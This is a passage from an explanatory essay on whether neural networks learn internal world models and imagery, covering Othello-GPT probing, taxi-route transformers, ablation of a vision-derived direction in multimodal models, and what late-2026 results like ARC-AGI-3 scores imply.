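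The network represents the board more simply than the first probes suggested. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, had done badly at telling black discs from white ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, showed that these probes work well if they classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence for the same idea.

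Othello-GPT is a clear case of a network that learned a model of its world without engineers building one in, and it updates that model as the game goes on. This doesn't mean that it simulates future moves. The model also doesn't need to be a picture, since a list of labels for the 64 squares describes the board completely.

### A good map and a lost driver

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network has a coherent model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it ignores the board.

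Their own test uses longer sequences. If two series of moves lead to the same position, the same continuations should be possible after both. They applied this test to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "south-west". A model trained on shortest routes almost always predicted a legal turn, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, but it scored only 10% on the test of equivalent routes. A model trained on random walks scored 50%. When the researchers drew a map from this model's routes, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

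The shortest-route model also performed poorly after detours. It produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, and 8% when they replaced 10%. Larger language models had similar problems with logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but scored 21% on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

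A model with a good map can still take a wrong turn if it loses track of where the taxi is, so these failures don't prove that the taxi models lacked a proper map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's hidden states and found that it usually failed because it lost track of the taxi's location. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the hidden states at least 90% of the time. They also edited the hidden states to "move" the taxi to a different intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct turn for the new location.

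The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of numbers. On unusual routes, especially long ones still far from their destination, the pattern for the correct location became weaker and other patterns interfered with it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern, the proportion of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success with frequent detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

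They also found a signal for the direction of the destination. Removing it left the turns legal but made it much harder for the model to reach distant places. The model therefore seems to choose each turn using its location and the direction of its destination, which doesn't require simulating the route in advance.

Vafa and colleagues were right about the other taxi models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the location for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in one trained on slightly varied shortest routes. The training data probably explains much of this, since random walks include street connections that a sensible route would avoid. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello, where a model trained on artificial games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed. A network can therefore learn a coherent model without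 a built-in simulator, but good performance on ordinary cases does not guarantee that it has.

### Removing a visual direction from text-only reasoning

The Othello and taxi networks never trained on images. Many current language models have, and they might use some of what they learned from images even when a question contains only words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested this by ablation. The method has three steps:

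1. They average the model's internal numbers for text, do the same for images, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction that separates the two.
2. They give the model a question in words. As it reasons, they remove the part of each hidden state that lies along this direction.
3. They compare the effect on spatial tasks, such as following directions on a grid, with the effect on symbolic tasks, such as working out whether a combination of "true", "false", "and" and "not" is true.

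If $\mu_{\text{text}}$ and $\mu_{\text{visual}}$ are the two averages, the direction $v$ and the altered hidden state $h'$ are

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{text}} - \mu_{\text{visual}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the hidden state's component along $v$ to remove, and $\alpha = 1$ removes all of it. If a hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and $v$ were (1, 0), full removal would leave (0, 4). Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so removing one direction leaves nearly all of the information.

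The clearest result came from Chameleon-7B, a model that handles pieces of images and text as items in a single vocabulary. Removing the direction at one early layer lowered its accuracy on the direction-following task by 27.6 percentage points but raised its accuracy on the true-or-false task by 5.6 points, a difference of 33.2 points. In a similar test across several layers, none of 101 random directions had a comparable effect, so just any small disturbance of the network would not be expected to cause this damage.

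To test whether image training was responsible, the researchers removed the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only counterpart. Its accuracy at following directions fell by only 2.0 points, compared with 27.2 for Chameleon-7B in the matching test, so they conclude that image training introduced the effect. This control is convincing only if both networks use the same direction for the same information. Separately trained networks generally don't, and the researchers found that such directions do not carry over between model families. LLaMA-7B might have an equivalent direction of its own that the test missed.

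The Qwen models are a better comparison because the text and vision versions are more closely related. When a direction found in Qwen2.5-VL was removed from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, performance fell 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on symbolic ones. So a model can learn at least part of this ability from text, and image training seems to strengthen it.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten model versions from six families. They found the effect in nine with their standard methods and in the tenth after measuring the direction differently. The details varied a good deal. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction barely affected performance on the task of following directions, and the main evidence came from questions about coloured objects. In BAGEL, the unified multimodal model that others had trained to draw folded paper and cubes, the removal also lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by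 53.6 points, so the damage was not limited to spatial reasoning.

### Mental rotation without the visual direction

The researchers also wrote text versions of classic imagery tasks, with four possible answers to each question. Chameleon-7B did no better than chance on any of them, so only the Qwen models could provide evidence. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-32B, where guessing would give 25%:

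| Task | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation, easier | 78% | 23% |
| Mental rotation, harder | 61% | 15% |
| Paper folding, easier | 89% | 50% |
| Taking another viewpoint, easier | 54% | 32% |
| Taking another viewpoint, harder | 62% | 36% |

The large falls for mental rotation are partly due to the model often failing to finish its answer within the length allowed. The proportion of questions it finished fell from 77% to 40%. For paper folding, the proportion fell from 89% to 50%, the same as its accuracy, so unfinished answers might explain the whole drop. The viewpoint questions are better evidence because the model finished nearly all of them before and after the removal. Its answers were still clear afterward, but more of them were wrong. Removing random directions changed its accuracy on these questions by no more than 4 points.

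Zhang and colleagues call the reasoning "vision-shaped" to mean that it uses representations that image training introduced or strengthened. They do not infer that the models form pictures. Their experiment shows that a model needs something along this direction to answer correctly, but not what format the information takes or how the model uses it. The part they remove amounts to one number in each hidden state, which is too little to hold an image.

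The direction also matters for some tasks that involve no layout. When Qwen3-VL-32B recalled the colours and materials of objects in a written description, removing the direction reduced its accuracy from 100% to 29%. The removal hardly affected Qwen3-VL-8B on that task, but it reduced the model's accuracy from 96% to 44% at tracking objects that changed colour 12 times. A list of each object's properties would be enough for either task. The direction may therefore help a model keep properties attached to the right objects, which is useful for imagining a scene but is not the same as seeing one.

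BAGEL has one pathway for reading images and another for generating them. Removing the direction from the generating pathway lowered scores on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on symbolic ones, while removing it from the reading pathway did not selectively hurt spatial tasks. This hints that training to generate images matters more than training to read them, perhaps because it leaves spatial information in a more compact form. Confirming this would require training otherwise identical models with and without image generation.

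### What general progress shows about the need for imagery

The most capable systems of late 2026 succeed at tasks far harder than recognising an umbrella, including ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

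*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in the same month, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

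These results refute any prediction that language models would remain unable to solve hard, unfamiliar problems. The ARC-AGI-3 result is more relevant to simulation, because a player in a new environment benefits from predicting what each action will do. The proof is weaker evidence about imagery, because checking it requires no pictures and nobody can tell from the finished proof whether anything like a picture helped Claude find it.

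These results don't rule out imagery in these systems. Zhang and colleagues describe training on both images and text as standard for large language models, and their ablations show that such training can affect reasoning about text. *Artificial Phantasia* notes that the leading companies rarely disclose how they design their models. A system could get the same score by using a learned world model, writing code that simulates the problem, or reasoning entirely in words. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores also shows that the software around a model can greatly affect its score.

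The opposite conclusion, that these systems succeed because they trained on images, has no better support. A model may have trained on millions of pictures and still not use what it learned from them in a proof. To find out, researchers would have to remove what the model learned from images and see whether it still succeeds, as Zhang and colleagues did with much smaller models. That requires access to hidden states, which companies do not normally give to users of their most capable models.

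Progress so far therefore weakens the claim that engineers must build in a simulator more than it weakens the other versions of the design claim. If these systems contain no hand-built simulator, this level of ability does not require one. The systems may still have learned to simulate for themselves. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives some reason to expect that such capable agents have at least a learned model, and Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn one from text-like sequences alone.
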